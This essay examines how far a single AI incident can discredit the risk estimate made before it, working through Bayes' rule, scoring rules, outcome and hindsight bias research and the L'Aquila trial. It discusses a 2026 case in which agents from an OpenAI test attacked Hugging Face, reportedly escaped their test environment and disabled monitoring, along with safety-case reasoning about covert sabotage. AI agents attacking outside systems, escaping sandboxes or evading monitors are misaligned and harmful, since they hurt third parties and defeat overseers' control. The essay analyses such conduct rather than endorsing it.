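# What an AI Incident Shows About the Risk Estimate Made Before It

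## What a risk estimate says before an incident

A risk estimate is a statement, made before people use an AI system, of how likely the system is to cause a given harm. The assessor is whoever makes the estimate, usually the company that built the system but sometimes an outside evaluator. An incident is an unwanted event involving an AI system, whether or not the event causes serious harm. When an incident follows a reassuring estimate, people have to decide whether the estimate was bad or the event was just unlikely, and their answer affects how much they trust the next one.

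On 26 June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, had reached the highest level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR was also reassured that the model misbehaved openly, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would catch anything worse. On 11 July AI agents from an OpenAI test of several models, including Sol, began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later counted about 700 attackers in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an unreleased research model was the main driver of the attack and that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

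Those facts do not show whether the June judgement was bad. METR had given no probability for an attack of this kind, so there is no number to compare with the event. What an event can show about an estimate depends first on the form of the estimate.

### Four forms of estimate

The simplest kind of risk estimate is a numerical probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

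Some risk estimates can be checked much sooner than others. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests and risk judgements for the model, forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break the company's harassment policy. A popular chatbot handles 100,000 turns quickly, so a forecast like this can soon be compared with real use. Even so, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had since made large changes to the simulation behind them.

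Many assessors prefer to describe risk in words rather than figures. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It raised its rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The April rating covered the risk that the model, acting on its own, would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm later more likely. It excluded honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic also assessed separately how likely the model was to attempt such tampering and how likely an attempt was to succeed. These details help a reader, but "very low" could still mean one in a hundred or one in a million. *A Methodology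 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues more generally that a prediction resting on a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify than one with a figure in it, and so is much less useful for improving the risk model.

A risk estimate can also be a judgement that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, as METR's was in June. In the July system card, OpenAI placed Sol at "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". OpenAI reported that Sol had found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits in testing but had not managed an autonomous attack from start to finish on a hardened target. Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds like these on what a model can do, but capabilities are only the source of risk, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that the definitions of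 "High" and "Critical" implicitly rank capabilities by the probability and severity of harm, with minimal detail on how anyone determines either. It recommends estimating both explicitly for each way that harm could come about. Until developers do that, a reader can learn that a model is below a threshold without learning how probable the harm is.

The longest form of risk estimate is what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument in which numbered claims, each with its evidence, lead to a conclusion about risk. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman described Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk as the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control. Anthropic has since produced others, including a February 2026 report in which it argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus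 4.6 was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's August 2026 report makes eight main claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, explains how they fit together. Anthropic divides misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) into kinds, and calculates the risk from each kind by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch them. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment, and if the models could not have hidden it, there is probably none. As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims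 would fail if the first were false.

A probability between zero and one doesn't rule an event out, so the event can't contradict it outright. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and the general public gave 35%. If such an event happens in 2030, both groups will have allowed for it. Risk ratings don't rule events out either, and their vagueness makes them even harder to contradict.

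An incident can more easily disprove a threshold judgement, because a model that fails every test for an ability may still have it, and one success proves that it does. OpenAI's record of its own tests would remain true, but OpenAI's inference that Sol lacks a certain ability would be disproved if Sol displayed that ability even once. The incident has to involve the same model and the ability in question, which can't be assumed when several models and hundreds of agents took part. Even a clear contradiction would not show how likely serious harm had been.

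When a risk estimate rests on a structured argument, an incident can weaken particular claims in it. Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to arise by accident, partly because of experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models. After the Hugging Face attack, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic became less confident in that claim but kept the larger claim it supported. This was not improper, since a conclusion that loses one supporting argument may have others, and may be true even if it has none.

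How much one failure raises the probability of an accident depends on how the failures combine, and an engineer can calculate it when each failure has a probability. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (De Persis, Bosque and colleagues, 2019) studies spacecraft that might explode during re-entry. It uses a fault tree, a diagram in which basic failures join through "and" and "or" to produce the accident. In one small example, the accident happens if failure 1 occurs, if failure 2 occurs, or if failures 3 and 4 occur together. An expert's answers give the four failures average probabilities of 2.0%, 6.8%, 1.5% and 4.3%, which makes the accident about 9% likely. Failure 1 would make the accident certain, but failure 3 would raise its probability only to about 13%, because the accident would still require one of the other failures.

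### Three questions after an incident

People who ask after an incident whether the estimate was any good may be asking any of three things.

Whether the estimate was wrong depends on whether its own argument, model and inputs were right, so that anyone could use its number as it stood. Whether the assessor is unreliable also depends on the assessor's other estimates. The current risk depends on the system as it is after the incident, including any repairs its owners have made and anything they have just learned about it.

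Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance that a company's coding agent will delete a customer's database in its first year, and within the year the agent deletes one. The deletion prompts an investigation, which finds that the assessor believed the agent could only read the live data, when it could also write to it. The estimate was wrong because of that mistake, not because the deletion happened. But the assessor has a good record: across 300 estimates of this kind, the events have happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The company then withdraws the agent's permission to write, which brings the risk well below 1%. Whether the estimate was wrong, whether the assessor is reliable and how high the risk is now are separate questions, and someone who treated them as one would wrongly conclude from the deletion that the assessor was worthless and the risk high.

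Reviewers can find fault with a risk estimate before any incident occurs. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and had significant problems of analytical rigour. Because this conclusion is about the report's reasoning, the risk may still have been very low.

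Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the July attack, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in a personal capacity. She had found the incident far more severe than she expected, and thought that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of a "rogue deployment", a covert and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. A reader could agree with all of this and still think METR was right in June about what Sol could do, because her forecast was about future agents.

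### A die that may be loaded

To get further with any of the three questions takes a little probability theory, and one die is enough to explain it.

The probability that a fair die lands on six is 1/6, although any single throw either gives a six or doesn't. This probability has two common readings. As a frequency, it means that in a long run of throws about one in six will be a six. As a degree of belief, it means that someone who knows only that the die is fair should regard five to one as fair odds against a six. The two readings agree for a die because it can be thrown again. If the die were destroyed after one throw, there would be no long run, and the 1/6 could only express a degree of belief. A risk estimate for one AI model in one particular year is rather like the probability for a die that can be thrown only once.

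Now suppose the die came out of a box of 600, and that 60 of these are loaded so that they land on six half the time. The loaded dice look like all the others. Two sorts of uncertainty are now in play. Which sort of die this is was a fact before anyone touched it, and a careful weighing would reveal it, so uncertainty about that is ignorance. How the die will land is randomness, and it remains for someone who has done the weighing. (With a complete physical description of the throw, the landing might turn out to be a matter of ignorance too, but nobody has one.) The probability of a six mixes the two:

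$$0.9\times\tfrac{1}{6}+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.20$$

The distinction between chance and ignorance matters because throwing a die can reduce only the ignorance. Someone who is unsure whether the die is fair learns a little about it from a six, while someone who is certain that it is fair learns nothing.

The prior, or the probability before the throw that the die is loaded, is 10%. The posterior is the probability after the throw, given the result. To find it, imagine throwing all 600 dice once. The 60 loaded dice should give about 30 sixes and the 540 fair dice about 90. About 30 of the 120 sixes come from loaded dice, so a die that has just shown a six has a 30/120, or 25%, chance of being loaded.

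Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary throwing, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{loaded}\mid\text{six})}{P(\text{fair}\mid\text{six})}=\frac{P(\text{loaded})}{P(\text{fair})}\times\frac{P(\text{six}\mid\text{loaded})}{P(\text{six}\mid\text{fair})}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Here it is 1/2 divided by 1/6, which is 3. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25% again.

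Two people can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether the die is loaded. If only one die in 1,000 were loaded, the same six would raise the probability of loading from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and it would be reasonable to keep playing.

An improbable event counts against a hypothesis only if a rival hypothesis made the event more probable. A fair die shows a three with probability 1/6, the same as a six. Suppose a loaded die shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten. The likelihood ratio for a three, loaded to fair, is then 0.6, so rolling a three is evidence that the die is fair.

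After the six, the probability of a six on the next throw is 0.75 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 1/2, or 25%. (The probability that the die is loaded is also 25%, but this is a coincidence.) If the first throw had been anything else, the probability of a six on the next throw would have dropped from 20% to 18.75%. The average of 25% and 18.75%, weighted by their chances of one-fifth and four-fifths, is exactly 20%. The average of the possible updated estimates, weighted this way, always equals the original estimate, so an assessor who expects the evidence to raise an estimate on average should have started with a higher one.

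Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events over many forecasts. An assessor who gives a 20% chance of a six before throwing each of the 600 dice, and then sees about 120 sixes, is well calibrated. So is a colleague who weighs every die first and says 50% for the loaded ones and 1/6 for the rest. The colleague knows more, and over enough throws will earn a better score under a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades forecasts against what happened. The two give different probabilities for any one die, yet neither is badly calibrated. If that die is fair, 20% was the wrong probability for it but the right estimate for someone who had not weighed it. A single throw cannot measure calibration, because the share of sixes will be either 0% or 100%, and neither matches 20%.

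There are four competing views of what one incident can show about the risk estimate made before it. The most forgiving is that one bad outcome does not show a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen to people who estimated well. The second is that a single event can discredit a very low estimate, because the event may have been far more likely if the assessor's model of the system was wrong. The third follows accident investigators in judging the reasoning behind the estimate, and uses the incident to find out which evidence and assumptions the assessor relied on. The fourth is that we can judge an estimate only as part of a long record of estimates compared with what actually happened.

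## The view that one bad outcome does not show a bad estimate

The earlier estimate was a 1% chance that a coding agent will delete a customer's database within a year. If that figure is right for each of many agents, about one in a hundred will delete a database in that time, and the estimate will look absurd to the customer who owned it. On this view, the customer has learned very little about the estimate. Anyone who dismissed assessors whenever a 1% event happened would lose some sound ones and keep careless ones who had been lucky.

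Decision researchers regard it as elementary that one bad outcome does not show a bad estimate. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the result. Supporters of the view add that people give outcomes too much weight, so someone who feels that an incident has discredited an estimate should distrust the feeling. The evidence that people overweight outcomes comes mostly from psychology.

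### Marking a decision down for its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments to test whether people think worse of a decision after a bad result even when the result gives them no new information. Results often do give new information, as when a patient's death leads the family to discover that the surgeon ignored a warning in the notes. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, and varied only the outcome.

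In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap between success and failure was 0.70. The gap might have been wider if each student had not seen both versions of every case, since many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

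Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed the outcome had not influenced them, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Perhaps the students did not believe that a real physician would know so little. To address this, Baron and Hershey replaced surgery with a roulette wheel in the third experiment. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and nobody can know more about a fair wheel than the odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the safe $200, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

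The bias also affected what people thought of the decision-maker. In the fourth experiment, 29 participants predicted how competent each physician would be in future, knowing that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the procedures. Bad results lowered these predictions by about 3.4 points out of 100. The effect was small, but Baron and Hershey had already excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes were relevant.

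The fifth experiment is the most relevant to whether to trust an assessor after an incident. In it, 111 students on a course about thinking and decision-making said how willing they were to let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the fellow student tried the mystery deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. Switching was sensible, because drawing a black card suggests that the mystery deck has many black cards. In another version, the fellow student won with the mystery deck, switched anyway, which made less sense, and won again. After the two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the fellow student choose and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became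 less willing, even though the student who lost had made the better decision.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps were larger than in the original study, but the two designs are too different for a close comparison.

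Aiyer and colleagues also found a gap of 0.64 among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, whereas nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked thought they should not. Much of the effect in the larger study may therefore come from people applying a principle they hold. The principle is mistaken in this case, since everyone knew that the risk was 8% and one death could not change that.

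But the 8% was correct only because the experimenters said so, whereas with an AI risk estimate, the number's correctness is in dispute. The experiments show that people will blame someone who acted on a sound estimate and was unlucky, but that doesn't mean a bad outcome is no evidence against an estimate that may be wrong.

### Thinking it was obvious all along

Hindsight bias is a mistake about the odds themselves, whereas outcome bias can occur even when people have the correct odds in front of them. In the classic experiments on hindsight bias, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the account and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. Others read the same account plus a sentence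 reporting one of the four as the true outcome. Three of the four reports were false, but the students did not know that.

Students who had not been told who won gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

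Fischhoff acknowledged that some of that rise might be reasonable, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about wars of that kind. He therefore asked a new group to answer as they would have without the report, and another group to guess what students without it had said. Knowing the outcome was no help with either question, but the students still gave reported outcomes too high a probability, by 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second.

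Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to the students. Those who had read of a British victory gave extra weight to a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it slightly less weight than students who were told no outcome. Someone who reads an AI company's test records after an attack faces the same difficulty, because a warning that came before the attack will stand out from similar warnings that no attack followed.

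Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three from the 2020s. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Pinto (2024) also found nothing significant. Seda and Pinto both looked for a link with symptoms of depression and describe their main result in almost the same words, so their failures to replicate may not be independent. Even so, outcome bias now has firmer support than the kind of hindsight bias Fischhoff measured.

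Hindsight bias can make people learn too much from an incident, but Fischhoff argued that it can also make them learn too little, because someone who was never surprised sees no reason to revise their beliefs. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this as a form of overconfidence. A commentator who calls an AI incident obvious may blame the assessor without revising their own beliefs about AI, even though those beliefs gave no better prediction of the incident than the assessor's estimate did.

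Writing an estimate down gives some protection against misremembering it. In another study that Fischhoff described, people forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 and later tried to recall their forecasts. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. People can correct this kind of error by checking a published figure of 1%, but they can still argue about what "very low" meant.

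### What one event does to a score

Scoring rules remove human judgement from the grading of forecasts. Suppose three assessors forecast the same event at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the assessor gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

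| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log penalty if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Under either rule, assessors expect the best score if they state the probability they believe. If the event happens in ten of 1,000 similar cases, an assessor who says 1% every time receives a total log penalty of about 56. The penalty is about 70 for an assessor who always says 0.1% and about 127 for one who always says 10%.

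The better estimate may not get the best score on a single event. In each of the ten cases where the event happened, a forecast of 10% scored better than one of 1%, but a forecast of 90% would have scored better than both, with a log penalty of only 0.105. When an event happens, the highest forecast always gets the best score, even if the reasoning behind it was foolish.

The rules also disagree about how badly the lowest forecast did. The Brier scores for 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.018, but the log penalties differ by 2.30:

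$$-\ln(0.001)-\bigl(-\ln(0.01)\bigr)=\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}=\ln 10\approx 2.30$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The event was ten times as probable if the true chance was 1% than if it was 0.1%, and the gap between the two log penalties is the logarithm of that ratio. A ratio of ten is real evidence for the higher number over the lower, which is a problem for the view that one event should never count. How far it should change a person's estimate depends on the prior, as with the die. The ratio also does not show that 1% was right, because the same event favours 10% over 1% by another factor of ten.

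A single score cannot show whether an assessor is well calibrated, any more than one throw of the die could. An assessor who gives an event a 0.1% chance receives a log penalty of 6.91 if it happens, whether the events they rate at 0.1% happen one time in a thousand or one time in five.

### Which estimates people go back and check

People rarely look up old forecasts when nothing went wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

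The 1,000 cases above show how large the distortion can be. An alarmist who said 90% every time would have log penalties totaling about 1 on the ten disasters, compared with 46 for the assessor who always said 1%. Over all 1,000 cases, the alarmist's total would be about 2,281, compared with 56 for the assessor. An audience that checks only the disasters will choose the worse forecaster, and an honest forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate.

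Forecasts look biased when people check them only after bad outcomes, even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. The staff then ask whether anyone had predicted such high demand. If they check the forecast only on days like this, they will usually find it too low, however accurate it was over the year, because they have picked days of unusually high demand. Similarly, if someone collects AI incidents and looks up the estimates made before them, every estimate below 100% will look too low.

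The incentive to exaggerate probably affects outside commentators more than AI developers. A commentator who predicts disaster every year loses little by being wrong, and should get little credit when one happens. A developer that publishes a high risk estimate may have to delay its own product, so there is more reason to suspect it of understating the risk.

Selection matters too when many assessors each make one estimate. Take 1,000 sound estimates of 1 in 1,000 for events that are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of the events happens is

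$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

or 63%. If one does, it will get the headlines, and readers who never hear of the other 999 estimates may conclude that the assessor was badly wrong. It would be like suspecting a lottery winner of fraud because that particular person was so unlikely to win.

This defence works only if there have been many estimates. With only 20 estimates of 1 in 1,000, all of them correct, the chance of at least one event is about 2%, so an assessor who blames bad luck is asking people to accept something quite improbable. The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful for AI. A company often tests successive models with similar methods, and one flaw in those methods could make many of its estimates wrong at once. It is also hard to count the estimates as low as 1 in 1,000, because many assessors publish ratings instead of figures.

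### Foreseeability in court

Judges and jurors deciding what a defendant should have foreseen already know what happened. The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants imagined themselves at a hearing before any flood and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against one. Others acted as jurors after a flood and, given parallel evidence about the risk, decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Three-quarters of those at the hearing thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the jurors found the city negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski tried to correct for hindsight in another group of jurors, but this made no significant difference.

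The best-known real case comes from L'Aquila, Italy, where months of small tremors had frightened residents by March 2009. At a meeting of a government commission on 31 March, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

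In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that the court was punishing their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge rejected this description, saying the defendants' fault was a superficial assessment of the risk, which had reassured some residents into staying indoors. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

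Boschi's statement was reasonable on 31 March, and the earthquake did not make it less so. De Bernardinis's claim about released energy was bad seismology when he made it, and would have been even without an earthquake. The appeal court's verdicts fit this difference better than the first judge's did. But it is hard to imagine anyone putting De Bernardinis on trial for a remark on television if there had been no earthquake.

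California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could break out of, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The objection to being singled out may be fair, but if the labs identified the challenge before July, that supports the allegation that the attack was foreseeable.

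An event can be foreseeable without being probable. A company can foresee a 1% chance that its agent will delete a database, and may have a duty to guard against it, even if the 1% estimate is sound. If California wins, that will not by itself show that anyone underestimated the probability of an attack.

A court can check most of the allegations against the facts as they stood before the attack, such as which safeguards OpenAI had removed. Hindsight is more likely to distort judgments about the missed signs. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *hindsight bias*, a reader objected that hindsight must sometimes be valid, since organisations do make avoidable mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered that following up every warning that had looked equally serious at the time would have been prohibitively expensive. To apply this to OpenAI, a court would need to know how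 many similar alerts its staff had seen and how many had turned out to be harmless. If the signs showed that agents were already outside the test environment, the excuse that there were too many warnings to follow up would be much weaker.

Boone also reported that the state cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A discovery made in October cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but it is relevant to the suit because California wants a judge to order changes to how the company works now. The California Attorney General's Office, announcing the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. That argument is about who should pay for a risk, and it could be right even if the company had estimated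 the risk correctly.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey told their participants that the decision-maker had known nothing more than they did. Baron and Hershey accepted that, without this assurance, a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision. Someone who does not know what odds the decision-maker had in mind may reasonably suspect, after a disaster, that the odds had looked poor. Similarly, someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed may reasonably start by presuming that somebody decided badly. This is the main reply to the view that one bad outcome shows little, and it applies when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did. Hershey and Baron examined the question in a later paper, *Judgment by outcomes* (1992).

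Suppose the heart operation's 8% death rate is an average over 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 are suitable for surgery and 36 of them die, while the other 100 are unsuitable and 44 of them die. The surgeon can tell from a scan whether a patient is suitable, but the family has not seen the scan and knows only that 80 patients in 1,000 die. Before the operation, the family should think there is a 10% chance that their relative is unsuitable. If he dies, that chance rises to 44 in 80, or 55%, and they are right to suspect that he was unsuitable. If they then see the scan and it shows that he was suitable, his death no longer gives them a reason for suspicion.

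Before an incident, the public usually can't see the information an AI developer has about its model's risks. People outside OpenAI could not have examined the unreleased model that drove the July attack, and had little way of knowing how its staff were running the test. Even the state of California used a subpoena to seek information from the company during its investigation, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baron and Hershey noted that outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to make it sound safe, whether or not it acts on it. An outsider can therefore be right to lose more confidence after an incident than an insider who has seen all the records.

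METR's investigation and OpenAI's own account of the attack help outsiders judge the test by what OpenAI's staff knew when they ran it. Readers who find that OpenAI made a serious mistake should blame it for that mistake, but not blame it more because the attack happened. A developer that publishes its evidence and reasoning before an incident gives the public less reason to judge it by the result.

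Some facts are unknown to everyone until the incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the attack gave both the company and the public new information about the agents, which they should use in judging the next test. It did not expose knowledge that OpenAI had been keeping to itself, at least about what its agents were doing that week. Likewise, a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to avoid that deck next time, but it doesn't show that the first choice was foolish unless the player could have looked through the deck beforehand and didn't.

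## The view that one event can discredit a very low estimate

Bad luck is a reasonable explanation when something with a stated chance of 1% happens, but a much less convincing one when the stated chance was one in a billion. If an assessor had given that second figure for a coding agent deleting a customer's database, and the agent deleted one within a month, the customer would, on this view, be right to suspect a mistake in the estimate, because assessors make mistakes far more often than once in a billion estimates. The customer could conclude that the number was probably wrong and that nobody should keep using it, even if the assessor had been careful.

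### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this reasoning exact. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they pointed out, has really given the chance of a catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

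$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The first term can't be larger than this figure, so when the figure is tiny, nearly all the risk may come from the second term. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion and the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the probability that the argument had been flawed would rise from 0.1% to about 99.9%.

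The same allowance of one in a million makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10%. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to be too high. For estimates in general, Ord and colleagues accept that an unknown flaw could just as easily make the estimate too high as too low.

Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of error to find out how often arguments fail. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, although the sums are simple and lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. Ord and colleagues concluded that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a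 mistake in each simple calculation was not unreasonable for people who estimate risks.

An estimate can be wrong despite correct arithmetic if the model leaves something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Sometimes the background theory is at fault. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay was heating the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

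Error rates like these can exaggerate the danger, because many flaws don't change the answer much. Most of the 11% were slips in rounding or copying. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State is a better example. Some people feared it might produce a form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. As Ord and colleagues noted, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk being estimated. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It did not account for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a universe in which such disasters had already destroyed the Earth. But correcting it lowered the estimate to under one in a trillion per year.

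The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure may be right if the physics is right, but the chance that a human argument is flawed is always far greater. Several independent arguments support a very low figure better than one does. Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons why black holes at the collider would be harmless, each meant to apply if the ones before it failed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But a second argument adds little if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the first.

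### One event, worked through

If the Earth were destroyed, nobody would be left to revise the estimate. After a lesser harm, people can reassess the estimate using the same quantities as the formula. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a particular accident at 1 in 10,000 a year. A reader thinks there is a 90% chance that this estimate is sound and a 10% chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the true risk is 1 in 50.

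Imagine 100,000 estimates like this, each for a different system. Of these, 90,000 are sound, and their systems should have about 9 accidents in a year. The other 10,000 are flawed, and theirs should have about 200. So of 209 accidents only 9, or about 4%, happen to systems with sound estimates. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accident})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{accident})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.0001}{0.02}=\frac{9}{200}$$

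Before the accident, the reader should have put the year's risk at

$$0.9\times 0.0001+0.1\times 0.02=0.00209$$

or about 0.2%, which is already 21 times the assessor's figure. Afterwards the calculation is the same with the new weights:

$$0.043\times 0.0001+0.957\times 0.02\approx 0.019$$

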